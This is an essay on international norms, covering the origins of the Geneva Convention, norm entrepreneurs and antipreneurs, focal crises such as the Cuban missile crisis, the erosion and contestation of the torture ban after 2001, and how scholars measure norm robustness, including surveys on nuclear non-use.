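Dunant was one of many people who helped the wounded at Solferino. Bugnion thinks he is remembered because he wrote about it, in *A Memory of Solferino*, printed in November 1862. The book begins as a conventional war story, with flags and bugles, and then turns to the men dying in churches and streets. Dunant framed their suffering as a betrayal by countries that had demanded every sacrifice of them and then deserted them once they were hurt. Officers could accept this argument without opposing war, because it was based on what an army owes its own men. He ended the book by proposing volunteer relief societies, formed in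 peacetime, and an international agreement to support their work. He sent copies to monarchs, ministers and generals.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began as a working group of a local charity, Geneva's Public Welfare Committee. The group first met in February 1863, with Dunant as secretary. In October its five members held a conference attended by representatives of sixteen states. According to EBSCO, the conference proposed national relief societies, neutral status for the wounded, a protective emblem for medical personnel, and further meetings to turn these principles into treaties.

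ICRC's *From the battle of Solferino to the eve of the First World War* reports that when Austria and Prussia invaded Denmark in February 1864, the committee sent two delegates to care for the wounded and to see whether its proposals could work in the field. The committee needed a government's help to secure a treaty, and the Swiss agreed to organise a diplomatic conference. In June they invited every European government, as well as the United States, Brazil and Mexico. Twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention on 22 August 1864. It obliged armies to care for wounded soldiers of either side and gave their medical services a common emblem, a red cross on a white background.

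Finnemore and Sikkink trace the neutrality of the wounded and of medical staff to "the efforts of one man". This gives too little credit to Gustave Moynier, who initiated the committee, and to the Swiss government. The battle of Solferino also explains less than the usual story suggests. The Crimean War had exposed similar neglect a few years earlier without leading to a treaty, and more than five years passed between Solferino and the Convention. The norm was easier to adopt because an army that spares enemy doctors gives up little, and its own wounded benefit when the enemy does the same.

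### Gatekeepers and antipreneurs

Many would-be norm entrepreneurs never find a platform. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studies causes that the leading advocacy organisations decline to adopt. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she asks why campaigners chose to fight "killer robots", which did not yet exist and were barely known to the public, rather than depleted uranium munitions, which critics blame for harming the health of thousands. Other organisations had long avoided the issue of killer robots, but readily joined the campaign once Human Rights Watch took the lead.

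Carpenter argues on the blog Duck of Minerva that norm entrepreneurs have to win over a few well-connected organisations, or hubs. Whether the entrepreneurs succeed depends on social ties within the network as well as on the merits of the cause. Powerful human rights organisations have largely ignored one of her cases, the campaign against infant male circumcision. This case fits poorly with Keck and Sikkink's view that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, because the campaigners say they are trying to do that.

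Carpenter and colleagues also ran focus groups with practitioners, reported in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014). Participants mentioned the entrepreneur, the adopting organisation and the wider political context, but they pointed far more consistently to the nature of the issue and to relations within the network. Because a crisis belongs to the political context, this is some evidence against treating crises as the main factor. The evidence is limited, since people may not know why they passed over a cause, and governments may react to shocks differently from charities. Carpenter accepts that a trigger event can sometimes put an issue on the agenda, but E-International Relations' *Review* of her book *"Lost" Causes* criticises her for giving no examples and not explaining why other such events go unnoticed.

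Advocates who find a platform for their cause still have to overcome those who prefer the existing rule. Bloomfield calls the defenders of an entrenched norm "antipreneurs" and argues that scholars have neglected them. Antipreneurs have the easier task because an entrepreneur must show both that the present rule does harm and that the new one would work, while an antipreneur can win by defeating either claim. Most people are also inclined to leave things as they are, and a new rule has no track record. These advantages also protect unwritten rules that rest only on long practice.

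International organisations give antipreneurs further ways to delay or block change, such as vetoes and control of budgets. In 2007 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, proposed a special adviser on the Responsibility to Protect, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Strong resistance in the General Assembly's budget committee delayed the funding until 2010.

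The dispute over whaling shows the advantage of defending an existing rule. The International Whaling Commission can change its catch quotas only by a three-quarters majority, which at first protected the whaling states. Opponents of whaling recruited new members, raising the total from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and the commission then cut commercial quotas to zero. The three-quarters rule now protected the ban, so Japan, Norway and Iceland, which still supported whaling, had to act as norm entrepreneurs to change it.

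By 2015 the International Whaling Commission had 89 members, divided about equally over whaling. Lifting its moratorium on commercial whaling required three-quarters of the votes. Bloomfield estimated that the whaling side needed about 45 more members, but this would give it only two-thirds. It would need about 89 more to outvote its 44 or 45 opponents by three to one. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, which the voting rule could not prevent because such rules can protect a norm only against states that remain members.

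### Focal points and focal crises

Because the status quo is hard to dislodge, scholars often look for a shock that weakened it. Jeffrey Legro, whose research Bloomfield uses, found that people seldom reconsider an established idea unless it fails catastrophically. Even then, the old idea usually survives unless a credible alternative already has some social support.

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why people can coordinate more easily when one option stands out. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had made no arrangement and could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Even if the station is not the best place to meet, it works because each person expects the other to think of it, and knows that the other expects the same. Schelling called such a solution a focal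 point. He thought that enemies could limit a war in this way without a formal agreement. For example, both sides can recognise a limit of "no gas" more easily than one of "some gas", which would leave them to guess how much is allowed.

A focal crisis is a shock that draws many actors' attention to the same danger and remedy at once. It can change both what governments fear and what they expect of each other. A government may have worried about a danger for years, but after a crisis that everyone has watched, it also knows that its rivals are worried and that they know it is worried too.

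Such a shock can reveal a harm that people had overlooked or underestimated, make one remedy stand out from the others, or make agreeing less politically risky at home, for instance by making it harder for critics to call a deal with the enemy a surrender. Each effect can occur without the others. Solferino revealed a harm to those who were there, but no common remedy stood out until Dunant's book appeared three years later. Even a remedy that stands out is of little use if one side prefers no agreement.

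### From the Cuban missile crisis to the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which permits nuclear tests only underground.

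The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows how a focal crisis can help turn an existing proposal into an agreement. Schelling and several others had suggested a direct link before the Cuban missile crisis, and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had campaigned for one. During the crisis, messages between the leaders took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio to save time. Both governments could see the danger of slow communication and how to fix it. The hotline, a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, limited no weapons and didn't need a vote in the US Senate. The two governments agreed to set it up within eight months of the crisis.

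The test ban owes less to the crisis. It dealt with radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world since March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing the following month. Thousands of scientists signed a petition against the tests, protest groups formed in several countries, and researchers found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. From November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain observed a testing moratorium based on separate announcements rather than a treaty. It lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961.

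The remedy was also older than the crisis. In August 1962, about seven weeks before American aircraft photographed the missiles, the United States and Britain had proposed a treaty with the same exception for underground tests, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. The crisis did not immediately make this remedy stand out. Over the following winter the two sides returned to the idea of banning all tests and argued over how many inspections to allow on Soviet territory. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, and the Americans wanted at least seven. When they could not agree, they turned to the partial ban. It was as simple as Schelling's "no gas", since it banned every test that was not underground, and each side could detect violations from outside the other's territory.

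The crisis probably did more to make the two leaders willing to agree. In his reply to Khrushchev on 28 October, Kennedy listed a test ban among the priorities for after the crisis. He was also harder to accuse of weakness after getting the missiles out of Cuba. In June 1963 he announced new talks in Moscow and pledged that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, but agreeing to it had still been politically difficult at home. Kennedy had campaigned hard for it and promised the military an active programme of underground tests.

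Two other developments also made a test ban more likely. States tested more nuclear weapons in 1962 than in any other year, and both superpowers had just completed large series of tests, so each had less to lose by stopping. The Soviet Union was also falling out with China, whose leaders opposed an agreement with Washington. Talks between the two communist parties broke down in Moscow in July 1963, just as the test ban negotiators were meeting there. If the Soviet government had still hoped to keep China as an ally, it would have had more reason to refuse a ban.

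The Cuban missile crisis explains the timing of the hotline better than that of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Fear of fallout explains why so many people wanted a ban, and the dispute over inspections explains why it was partial. The crisis may explain why the agreement came in 1963 rather than years later. That depends on why Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July 1963 after rejecting one in August 1962, and his motives are harder to document than Kennedy's. The Soviet Union continued testing in the atmosphere until late December 1962, so fright alone did not stop the tests.

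### Crises that produced no norm

The contamination of a Japanese fishing crew by nuclear fallout in 1954 revealed that testing harmed people everywhere, and within weeks Nehru had proposed a halt to tests. No treaty followed for nine years, because both superpowers still wanted to develop their weapons.

The Berlin crisis of 1961 destroyed an existing restraint. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear testing less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. In late October American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city, and days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Fear of war is supposed to have helped bring about the test ban in 1963, but it evidently did nothing for a ban in 1961.

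Bloomfield points out that a crisis can also help antipreneurs. In March 2011 Libya's dictator, Muammar Gaddafi, threatened the rebellious city of Benghazi, and the UN Security Council authorised military intervention. Supporters of the Responsibility to Protect celebrated this as a decisive precedent. But the intervention ended in the overthrow of the government, and Libya fell into chaos. Over a dozen states complained that NATO had abused the principle, and Bloomfield blames this reaction in large part for the lack of a similar intervention in Syria, where more than 200,000 people had died by the end of 2014.

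After the 2008 financial crisis, protesters and some governments attacked the norm that finance should largely regulate itself. Banks lobbied against change, while accounting firms and credit rating agencies made small concessions. In a study Bloomfield cites, Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn concluded that the reforms adjusted the old norm without replacing it. Timing can also defeat a reform. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* lists outside shocks among the things that can keep an issue off a government's agenda, since officials have limited attention.

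These failures show that crises do not reliably produce norms. A shock may still speed up agreement on a remedy that entrepreneurs have already prepared, provided that the states able to block it can tolerate it. This narrower claim is hard to test because scholars usually start from a norm and look back for its cause, and international crises are so common that they will nearly always find one. Suppose that ten crises were as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis and only one led to a treaty. A historian who began with the treaty would see a crisis followed by an agreement and miss the other nine crises.

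The definition of a focal crisis makes this selection problem worse. Researchers can most easily tell that attention settled on one remedy when states later adopted it, so they may not apply the label to crises that led nowhere. For a fair test, they would choose crises by criteria fixed in advance, such as the number of deaths or the alert level of nuclear forces. They would then record for each crisis whether a remedy was already in draft and whether a norm followed within, say, ten years. They would need to examine quiet periods in the same way, because some norms spread without a crisis. The campaign against land mines, for example, responded to injuries that had been accumulating for decades.

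## Dispute, erosion and the death of norms

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle ends with a norm that hardly anyone questions. Many later scholars doubt that norms reach this stage, or at least that they stay there. Some think that argument sustains norms, while others think a powerful state can destroy a norm by arguing against it. Both groups have used the ban on torture after 2001 as a test case.

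### Argument as a normal condition

A general rule needs interpreting whenever someone applies it to a particular case. Stimmer, in *The Politics of International Norms*, gives the example of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its drafters did not foresee that the internet would let governments watch people abroad on a huge scale, so they left open whether the right to privacy extends beyond a state's borders. Negotiators also leave some rules vague on purpose because they cannot agree on anything clearer.

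In the political scientist Antje Wiener's theory, norms guide what people do, and people also remake norms by arguing about them. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, criticise the life cycle for its "stability assumption", the idea that a norm keeps one meaning once states have institutionalised it. Officials from different countries may not notice that they read a norm differently until they have to apply it. In 2008, after a cyclone struck Myanmar and its rulers limited foreign aid, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested using the Responsibility to Protect to deliver aid without the rulers' consent. Most governments thought this a misuse of the principle, but it matched how French officials had thought about protecting people since the 1980s.

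Wiener separates *reactive* contestation, such as protest against a breach, from *proactive* contestation, in which people help work out what a norm should require. She thinks norms gain legitimacy if everyone they affect has regular access to proactive contestation, and concludes that "only a contested norm can ever be a good norm". This is partly a claim about what makes a norm worth having. A norm could become more legitimate through open debate and still stop restraining the few governments able to break it.

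Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True, whom Stimmer quotes, also treat norms as processes rather than finished things, and stress that norms compete with one another. Supporters of human rights, for instance, have to keep defending them against claims of sovereignty.

Wayne Sandholtz describes norm change as a cycle. A government does something that existing rules neither clearly allow nor clearly forbid. Others criticise or defend the act, citing earlier cases, and the outcome becomes a precedent for the next dispute. The right of self-defence went through such a cycle. The UN Charter allows a state to use force if it suffers an armed attack. In the 1980s and 1990s the United States claimed that this covered military strikes in response to terrorism, and other states disputed the claim. After the attacks of September 2001, most governments approved or stayed silent when the United States invaded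 Afghanistan, whose rulers had sheltered the attackers. The Charter's wording did not change, but states now accept more uses of force under it, which shows that a dispute can clarify a rule while weakening the restraint it imposes.

### Disputing the application or the validity of a norm

If argument is normal, scholars need a way to tell harmless disputes from dangerous ones. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann proposed the best-known distinction, between disputes over how a norm applies and disputes over its validity, meaning whether it is right at all. An official who asks whether keeping a prisoner awake for days counts as torture is disputing how the ban on torture applies. One who says that governments may torture to stop a bomb is disputing the ban's validity. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's working paper, *Things we lost in the fire*, argued that disputes over application leave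 the norm itself unquestioned, while disputes over validity often weaken it over time.

In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues tested this on six cases. Four are contemporary: the torture ban, the Responsibility to Protect, the duty to prosecute international crimes under the International Criminal Court, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. The other two are the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which states licensed private ships to seize enemy merchant vessels. For each norm, they compared the kind of dispute with how robust the norm was. They judged robustness partly by what states did and how others reacted to violations. They found that norms were likely to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only how to apply them, as long as the dispute did not become permanent.

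They also asked why some challengers move on to attacking a norm's validity. In the contemporary cases this depended on whether states thought the international institutions treated them fairly, and in the historical cases on the challengers' relative power. Among the contemporary cases, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024) report in *Contestation from Within* that African objections to the duty to prosecute grew more radical and spread into a broader challenge to international criminal justice, whereas American objections to the torture ban did not spread. They attribute the difference to the strong hierarchy of international criminal justice, which caused frustration that the looser human rights committees did not.

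The distinction is hard to apply because someone has to decide what a norm's core is, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann themselves call the boundary "muddy". Stimmer (2025) reports in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* that they coded a statement putting another norm above the Responsibility to Protect as an attack on validity. A critic could just as well call that a dispute about which norm applied. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann tried to define the core by what states thought it was when they first set the norm, but Stimmer objects that this treats the core as fixed when practice keeps changing it.

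A government can also deprive a norm of most of its effect without challenging its validity. If it defines torture so narrowly that its interrogators can do almost anything, it has formally disputed only how the norm applies. The proviso about permanent disputes covers some of these cases, but nobody can tell during a dispute whether it will be permanent.

### Can norms die?

In 2009 Ryder McKeown named the reverse of the life cycle "norm regress", in which a norm that a state had internalized loses its influence. He studied the American use of torture. *How Norms Die* (2014) explains how this can happen in a democracy. Limits on the use of force become most firmly established among professionals, such as military officers, who are somewhat insulated from politics and expect to act consistently for years. In a panic, politicians can bypass these professionals by appealing to the public interest.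 On this account, democratic governments respond to public feeling, which leads them to adopt humanitarian norms readily but can also lead them to abandon those norms.

Panke and Petersohn argue that challengers usually try to change a norm through negotiation if an international organisation or treaty regime gives them a place to do so, and otherwise stop complying. Either way, in their account, the outcome depends on whether the challengers are stronger than the defenders. If they are, what happens to the norm depends on how precise it is and how stable its surroundings are, because states cannot easily reinterpret a precise norm to suit new conditions. A tacit norm has no forum of its own, so the first open sign of a challenge to it may well be a violation.

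In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examine four norms that other scholars had described as dead or dying: the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the norm that states should declare war before fighting. In their view, none of the four disappeared. States modified norms, replaced them or let them become obsolete. Percy and Sandholtz think other scholars went wrong by studying each norm in isolation and treating compliance as the measure of its strength. They argue that a norm can survive many violations because it forms part of a larger structure of norms, and that it dies only if the whole area of life it regulated disappears.

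Part of this disagreement is about what "death" means. Percy and Sandholtz say that to die is to "cease to exist in any form", which very few norms will ever do. In the Second World War both Germany and the United States ordered their submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. Even if the norm against doing so survived in some form, it did not protect the sailors on those ships. For anyone who relies on a rival's restraint, a norm that is suspended for four years and then revived may have failed completely. Percy and Sandholtz are more convincing about the long run, since scholars who declared norms dead were often writing while those norms were still in dispute.

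### The torture ban after 2001

The UN Convention against Torture of 1984 forbids torture in all circumstances, including war and emergency. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain that officials inflict intentionally for purposes such as getting information. A separate article covers lesser ill-treatment, but the line between that and torture is vague.

An older case, which Lesch (2023) traces in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, had blurred that line further. In Northern Ireland in 1971, British forces hooded detainees, made them stand against walls, subjected them to loud noise and deprived them of sleep and food. The European Commission of Human Rights called this torture. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was inhuman treatment but not torture, a word the judges reserved for especially cruel acts. Britain and the United States later tried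 and failed to get this narrower reading into the UN convention.

In 2002, within a year of the September 11 attacks, an American government memorandum cited the European ruling to defend what officials called "enhanced interrogation". The methods included waterboarding, stress positions, beatings and mock burials. President George W. Bush kept saying in public that the United States did not torture. He affirmed the norm while his government broke it, which Stimmer calls covert exceptionalism. The case fits the idea of a dispute over how a norm applies, but it also fits McKeown's fear that a state can make a norm meaningless while praising it.

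In 2006 the UN Committee against Torture, ten experts who cannot issue binding rulings, questioned an American delegation. The committee, which had over 3,000 pages of reports from campaign groups, found that the United States had violated the convention and told it to stop waterboarding and other named methods. In 2008 it published a general comment, a formal statement of how it reads the treaty, which closed the gaps that American and Israeli officials had used. The comment stated that the duty to prevent ill-treatment largely overlaps with the duty to prevent torture, that terrorism justifies no exception, and that the convention applies wherever a state has actual control. The UN General Assembly cited the comment in a resolution endorsing the ban as absolute, although the US State Department denied that the comment had any legal effect.

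President Barack Obama withdrew the interrogation methods soon after taking office in 2009. In 2014 American officials returned to the committee and accepted that the methods had been torture. Some governments had copied the American arguments in the meantime, but the challenge won little international support. Stimmer's *Norm Clarification* (2025) concludes that the dispute temporarily weakened the ban, and that the widespread rejection of the American reading then reaffirmed it.

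Lesch goes further and argues that violations develop norms, because institutions have to decide what counts as a breach. He shows convincingly that the committee made the written standard clearer. Its influence on American conduct is harder to establish, because the methods ended more than two years after its finding and days after a change of president. The election may have mattered more. The British record is also discouraging. Lesch notes that British forces used the same five techniques again in the early 2000s, three decades after their government faced an international case over them.

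The torture ban survived the failed attempt by the strongest state in the world to rewrite it. The case still counts against the last stage of the life cycle, because officials in a democracy that had ratified the convention set the ban aside within months of a shock. McKeown looked mainly at what one government did, while Percy and Sandholtz looked mainly at what states in general continued to expect. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) finds the same problem across the field, where scholars with different concepts of robustness often reach competing conclusions.

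### How disputes over interpretation end

Stimmer looks only at what the disputing governments end up agreeing on, so she does not need to define a norm's core. She splits each government's argument into a *frame* (the norm it cites) and a *claim* (the action it says should follow). Governments can agree on both, one or neither.

| Ending | Agreement on the norm | Agreement on the action | Example |
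|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Yes | Yes | Self-defence against Afghanistan, 2001 |
| Recognition | Yes | No | Rights of terror suspects under UN sanctions |
| Neglect | No | Yes | No-fly zone over Libya, 2011 |
| Impasse | No | No | Independence of Kosovo |

In the sanctions case, the UN Security Council and the European Court of Justice both accepted that suspects deserve due process. They still differ over whether an ombudsperson is enough or a court must review each listing. Their disagreement has been fairly stable because neither position plainly contradicts the principle.

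In the Libyan case, by contrast, Russia and China allowed the no-fly zone but did not accept the Responsibility to Protect as the reason for it. They cited Libya's special circumstances and requests from regional organisations, so they could refuse similar action in Syria without contradicting themselves. Stimmer concludes that agreement on the norm lasts better than agreement on the action, because governments that have accepted a reason find it harder to reject in the next case. Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson, whose scheme she adapted, had thought that agreement on the action settled a debate, at least for a while. Her view seems right for disputes that are likely to recur.

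Disputing whether a state broke a norm damages the norm less than disputing the norm itself. When the United States bombed Syrian forces in 2017 in response to a chemical attack, Russia condemned the strikes and questioned whether the Syrian government had carried out the attack, but it did not defend the use of chemical weapons.

Stimmer studied only well-established treaty law, but her reasoning suggests a weakness in tacit restraint. Suppose two rivals leave each other's satellites alone, one because it thinks attacking them is wrong and the other because it fears retaliation. They agree on the action but have never agreed on a reason for it, so either could abandon its restraint without going back on anything it had said.

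Such restraint could also change without a dispute. *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, 2025) describes four ways in which norms and everyday practice interact. One is deliberate contestation, but change can also come from accidental incompetence or from new skills that no longer match the old norm. If the rivals' engineers learn to jam a satellite for a few minutes without damaging it, they may start doing so before either government has asked whether that counts as an attack.

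## How the robustness of a norm is measured

The robustness of a norm is how much of its acceptance and influence on conduct it keeps when someone challenges it. Scholars cannot observe this directly, so they rely on indicators such as treaties, speeches, violations and reactions to violations. A norm can look strong on one indicator and weak on another.

### Why compliance misleads

Counting compliance can overstate a norm's robustness, because a state may keep a norm simply because it has no wish to break it. Austria, a landlocked member of the International Whaling Commission, observes the moratorium on commercial whaling without effort. Its compliance is therefore no evidence that the moratorium would restrain a government that wanted to hunt whales.

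Violations can also be a misleading measure of a norm's robustness. Simmons and Jo (2019) point out in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* that states often break rules that they and everyone else still regard as legitimate. They cite Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie's view that a norm's standing depends heavily on how the community judges a violation and responds to it. Panke and Petersohn also consider the response, since in their account a norm erodes when states break it and nobody punishes them.

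Treaties and resolutions are unreliable guides to a norm's robustness too. Governments may vote for the same resolution for different reasons, or accept it as a compromise that none of them much likes. A strong norm can also have weak law behind it, as Sarah Percy argued about the norm against mercenaries.

Most scholars now judge a norm's robustness by combining evidence about the rules, what states do and how others respond to a breach. Simmons and Jo agree with Richard Price that there is no formula for how much practice, by how many states, makes a norm settled.

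### The main schemes

Legro (1997) proposed three measures of a norm's robustness in *Which norms matter*. *Specificity* is how clearly a norm defines what it forbids and how well states understand it. *Durability* is how long the norm has been in force and how well it has withstood violations. *Concordance* is how widely governments accept the norm in treaties and diplomatic discussion. A ban on all poison gas that every major power had signed and kept for fifty years would score high on all three.

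Deitelhoff and Zimmermann measure a norm's robustness with four indicators. Acceptance and third parties' reactions to a breach show whether governments treat the norm as valid. Compliance and implementation, which means building the norm into domestic law, budgets and training, show whether it guides what they do. The scheme can detect when governments praise a norm but don't follow it. It has no obvious rule for comparing the robustness of that norm with that of one they follow but will not endorse.

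Any scale of robustness also needs an example of complete collapse. *Norm Disputes*, a summary of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's project from the Frankfurt peace research institute HSFK, describes slavery and privateering as practices whose norms eroded completely. The researchers can compare existing norms with these two to check whether their indicators fall when a norm is known to have collapsed.

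*Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) defines the strength of a norm as "the extent of collective expectations related to a principled idea". Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon measure it by international concordance with the idea and the degree to which states have institutionalised it, not by compliance. As with legalization, leaving out compliance lets researchers ask whether strong norms produce better conduct.

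Stimmer also measures strength by collective expectations, but looks at how clear they are, how many governments hold them (especially governments whose support is critical) and how many situations they cover. A vague promise not to torture would score low on clarity even if every government made it.

Simmons and Jo also consider how varied a norm's supporters are, which the other schemes mostly neglect. They look for support from states with different cultures and interests, from international organisations, from groups outside government, and from institutions at the international, regional and domestic levels. Varied support makes a norm more legitimate, since critics can't easily dismiss it as one region's values. It also spreads risk, an idea taken from investment theory. Just as a portfolio is safer if its assets don't all lose value at once, a norm is safer if no single shock would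 make all its supporters want to abandon it. If every state that supported a ban on war crimes faced the same kind of rebellion, they might all drop the ban together.

Simmons and Jo's example is the norm that individuals should answer for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a resolution referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. Its 58 co-sponsors made up fewer than a third of the UN's members, and nearly 70 percent of them were European. Support looked broader by other measures. A 2005 Gallup poll in 67 countries found about 45 percent of people favourable to the court and 13 percent unfavourable, although many knew little about it. Of roughly 300 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2015, about 60 had made some commitment to humanitarian rules. They conclude that the core norm is robust, but that disputes over where and how to apply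 it may be growing.

Simmons and Jo's scheme is good at finding evidence that others miss, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever weighs that evidence. A commitment by a fifth of rebel groups could equally count as evidence of weakness, and a favourable opinion of a court is weak support when it comes from people who have barely heard of the court. Simmons and Jo also accept that the weights should vary, and that norms about going to war may depend mainly on states. Diversity is even less useful for judging a restraint between two rivals, which has only two supporters.

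### Submarines, bombers and gas in the Second World War

Few scholars have checked whether a norm's robustness before a war predicts what states do during it. Legro did so for three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrict before 1939.

The submarine rules were the most robust on his measures. The 1936 London Protocol required submarine commanders to put the crew and passengers of a merchant ship in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop, and all the major naval powers accepted it. The rules against bombing cities were the least robust, because states had never adopted the draft lawyers drew up in 1923. The rules against poison gas fell in between. A 1925 treaty banned its use in war, but neither the United States nor Japan had ratified it.

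The submarine rules broke down within months, although they should have lasted longest if robust norms restrain states. Bombing stayed fairly limited until the spring of 1940 and then destroyed whole cities. The ban on gas, which had a middling score for robustness, held on the battlefields of Europe throughout the war, though Japan used gas in China.

Legro found that organizational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about the right way to fight, was a better predictor than a norm's robustness. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade. The British navy, which was built around the battleship and regarded submarines as a sideline, kept to the restrictions for longer. Since both countries had accepted the same protocol, its robustness cannot explain why they behaved differently. Britain's air force believed that bombing the enemy's homeland could win wars, while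 Germany's had prepared mainly to support the army. Gas suited hardly any army's idea of how to fight, so the generals did not press to use it even though they had stocks.

Organizational culture also helps explain why some accidents led to escalation and others did not. On the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship. A service that already wants to drop a restriction can treat such an incident as ending the restriction, while a service that prefers to fight in other ways can choose not to respond.

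The test counts heavily against judging a norm by its text and signatures. But the navies' cultures matched their countries' interests. Britain lived on imports that submarines could cut off, while Germany had far fewer merchant ships at sea for British submarines to attack. A plain calculation of advantage would therefore have favored the same choices as culture did. Norms may also influence culture, since an army that has heard for twenty years that gas is disgraceful is less likely to build its war plans around it. In that case, organizational culture would be one way the norm worked rather than a rival explanation.

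Fear of retaliation does not explain why armies refrained from using gas either. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, list wars, including those in Korea, Vietnam and Algeria, in which armies did not use chemical weapons although the enemy could not have retaliated in kind. The United States did not use gas against Japan even where it would have helped. These cases rule out one motive for restraint, but organizational culture and the norm both remain possible explanations.

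### Surveys on the use of nuclear weapons

Survey experiments measure the beliefs behind a norm more directly than treaties do. Researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers to see which details affect people's views.

*Atomic Aversion* reports an experiment in which Americans read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was making nuclear weapons. The president could order a conventional or a nuclear strike. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 percent chance, about half did. Most of those who still chose conventional weapons cited the danger of setting a precedent rather than moral objections, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post on an early version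 of the study.

In the first version, both weapons were equally likely to succeed, so people who cared only about success had no reason to prefer either, yet four in five avoided the nuclear one. Even when the nuclear weapon was twice as likely to destroy a terrorist bomb factory, about half still rejected it. The aversion is real, but it is plainly too flexible to be a taboo. The worry about precedent is harder to classify. Someone who fears that one nuclear strike would lead to others is thinking about consequences, but also assumes that present restraint depends on a shared expectation that a first strike would damage.

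Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a scenario with higher stakes. An American invasion of Iran had stalled, and pressing on to Tehran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender, which was expected to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in one version and two million in another. In the two-million version, slightly under half of respondents preferred the strike, but around 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered it. Approving of a decision already taken is easier than choosing it, but the 60 percent figure is still hard to reconcile with a public that finds nuclear use unthinkable.

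Later experiments by Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found a similar pattern in France, Britain and Israel. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) summarises the results: people prefer conventional weapons if all else is equal, accept nuclear weapons if they work better, and become less willing to accept them as civilian deaths rise.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery challenged the Iran study in 2020. They reran it with variations that tested what respondents knew about international law and introduced moral and legal arguments into the questions. They concluded that norms against targeting civilians "do exert a significant constraining effect on US public opinion". Other researchers have found less support for using nuclear weapons when respondents learn about the disadvantages.

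These results suggest that the original surveys recorded a first reaction. In a real crisis, lawyers, generals, allies and opposition politicians would argue in public, so opinions formed after hearing arguments may be the better guide. But politicians who favoured a strike would argue too, so an experiment that adds only objections will understate support.

Carpenter and Montgomery's finding also concerns the killing of civilians, whatever the weapon. Goddard and Larkin separate the norm against killing civilians from the belief that nuclear weapons are wrong in themselves. A strike on a remote bunker with a small, accurate nuclear warhead would still break the nuclear taboo, but the norm protecting civilians might even be used to justify it. Experiments that describe an attack on a city therefore can't measure the nuclear taboo on its own.

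Another objection is that imaginary wars carry no political stakes. In *The Trump Taboo Test*, Gelpi and Assaf (2020) tried to avoid this problem by using Donald Trump's real statements about nuclear weapons in an experiment before the 2016 American presidential election.

Officials may also think differently from the public. The Lawyers, Guns & Money post noted that almost nobody in either party in Washington was seriously discussing a nuclear attack on Iran, whereas some policymakers of the 1950s and 1960s favoured preventive nuclear war. Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War war games, which give better evidence about officials. The players worried about retaliation and about gaining a reputation as warmongers.

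### Scoring nuclear non-use

The schemes produce different ratings for the same norm. The table applies them to the unwritten core of nuclear restraint, that no state should use nuclear weapons first against anyone. The scores are rough judgements, and a reasonable critic could set several of them one step higher or lower.

| Indicator | Scheme | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Legro | Covers every nuclear weapon, but states dispute an exception for extreme self-defence | Medium |
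| Durability | Legro | No use since 1945, through many wars and crises | High |
| Concordance or acceptance | Legro; Deitelhoff and Zimmermann; Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon | Wide support among other states; nuclear powers reject a general ban but have made narrower promises | Medium |
| Third-party reactions | Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | No use since 1945 to react to | Unknown |
| Compliance | Deitelhoff and Zimmermann | Complete since 1945 | High |
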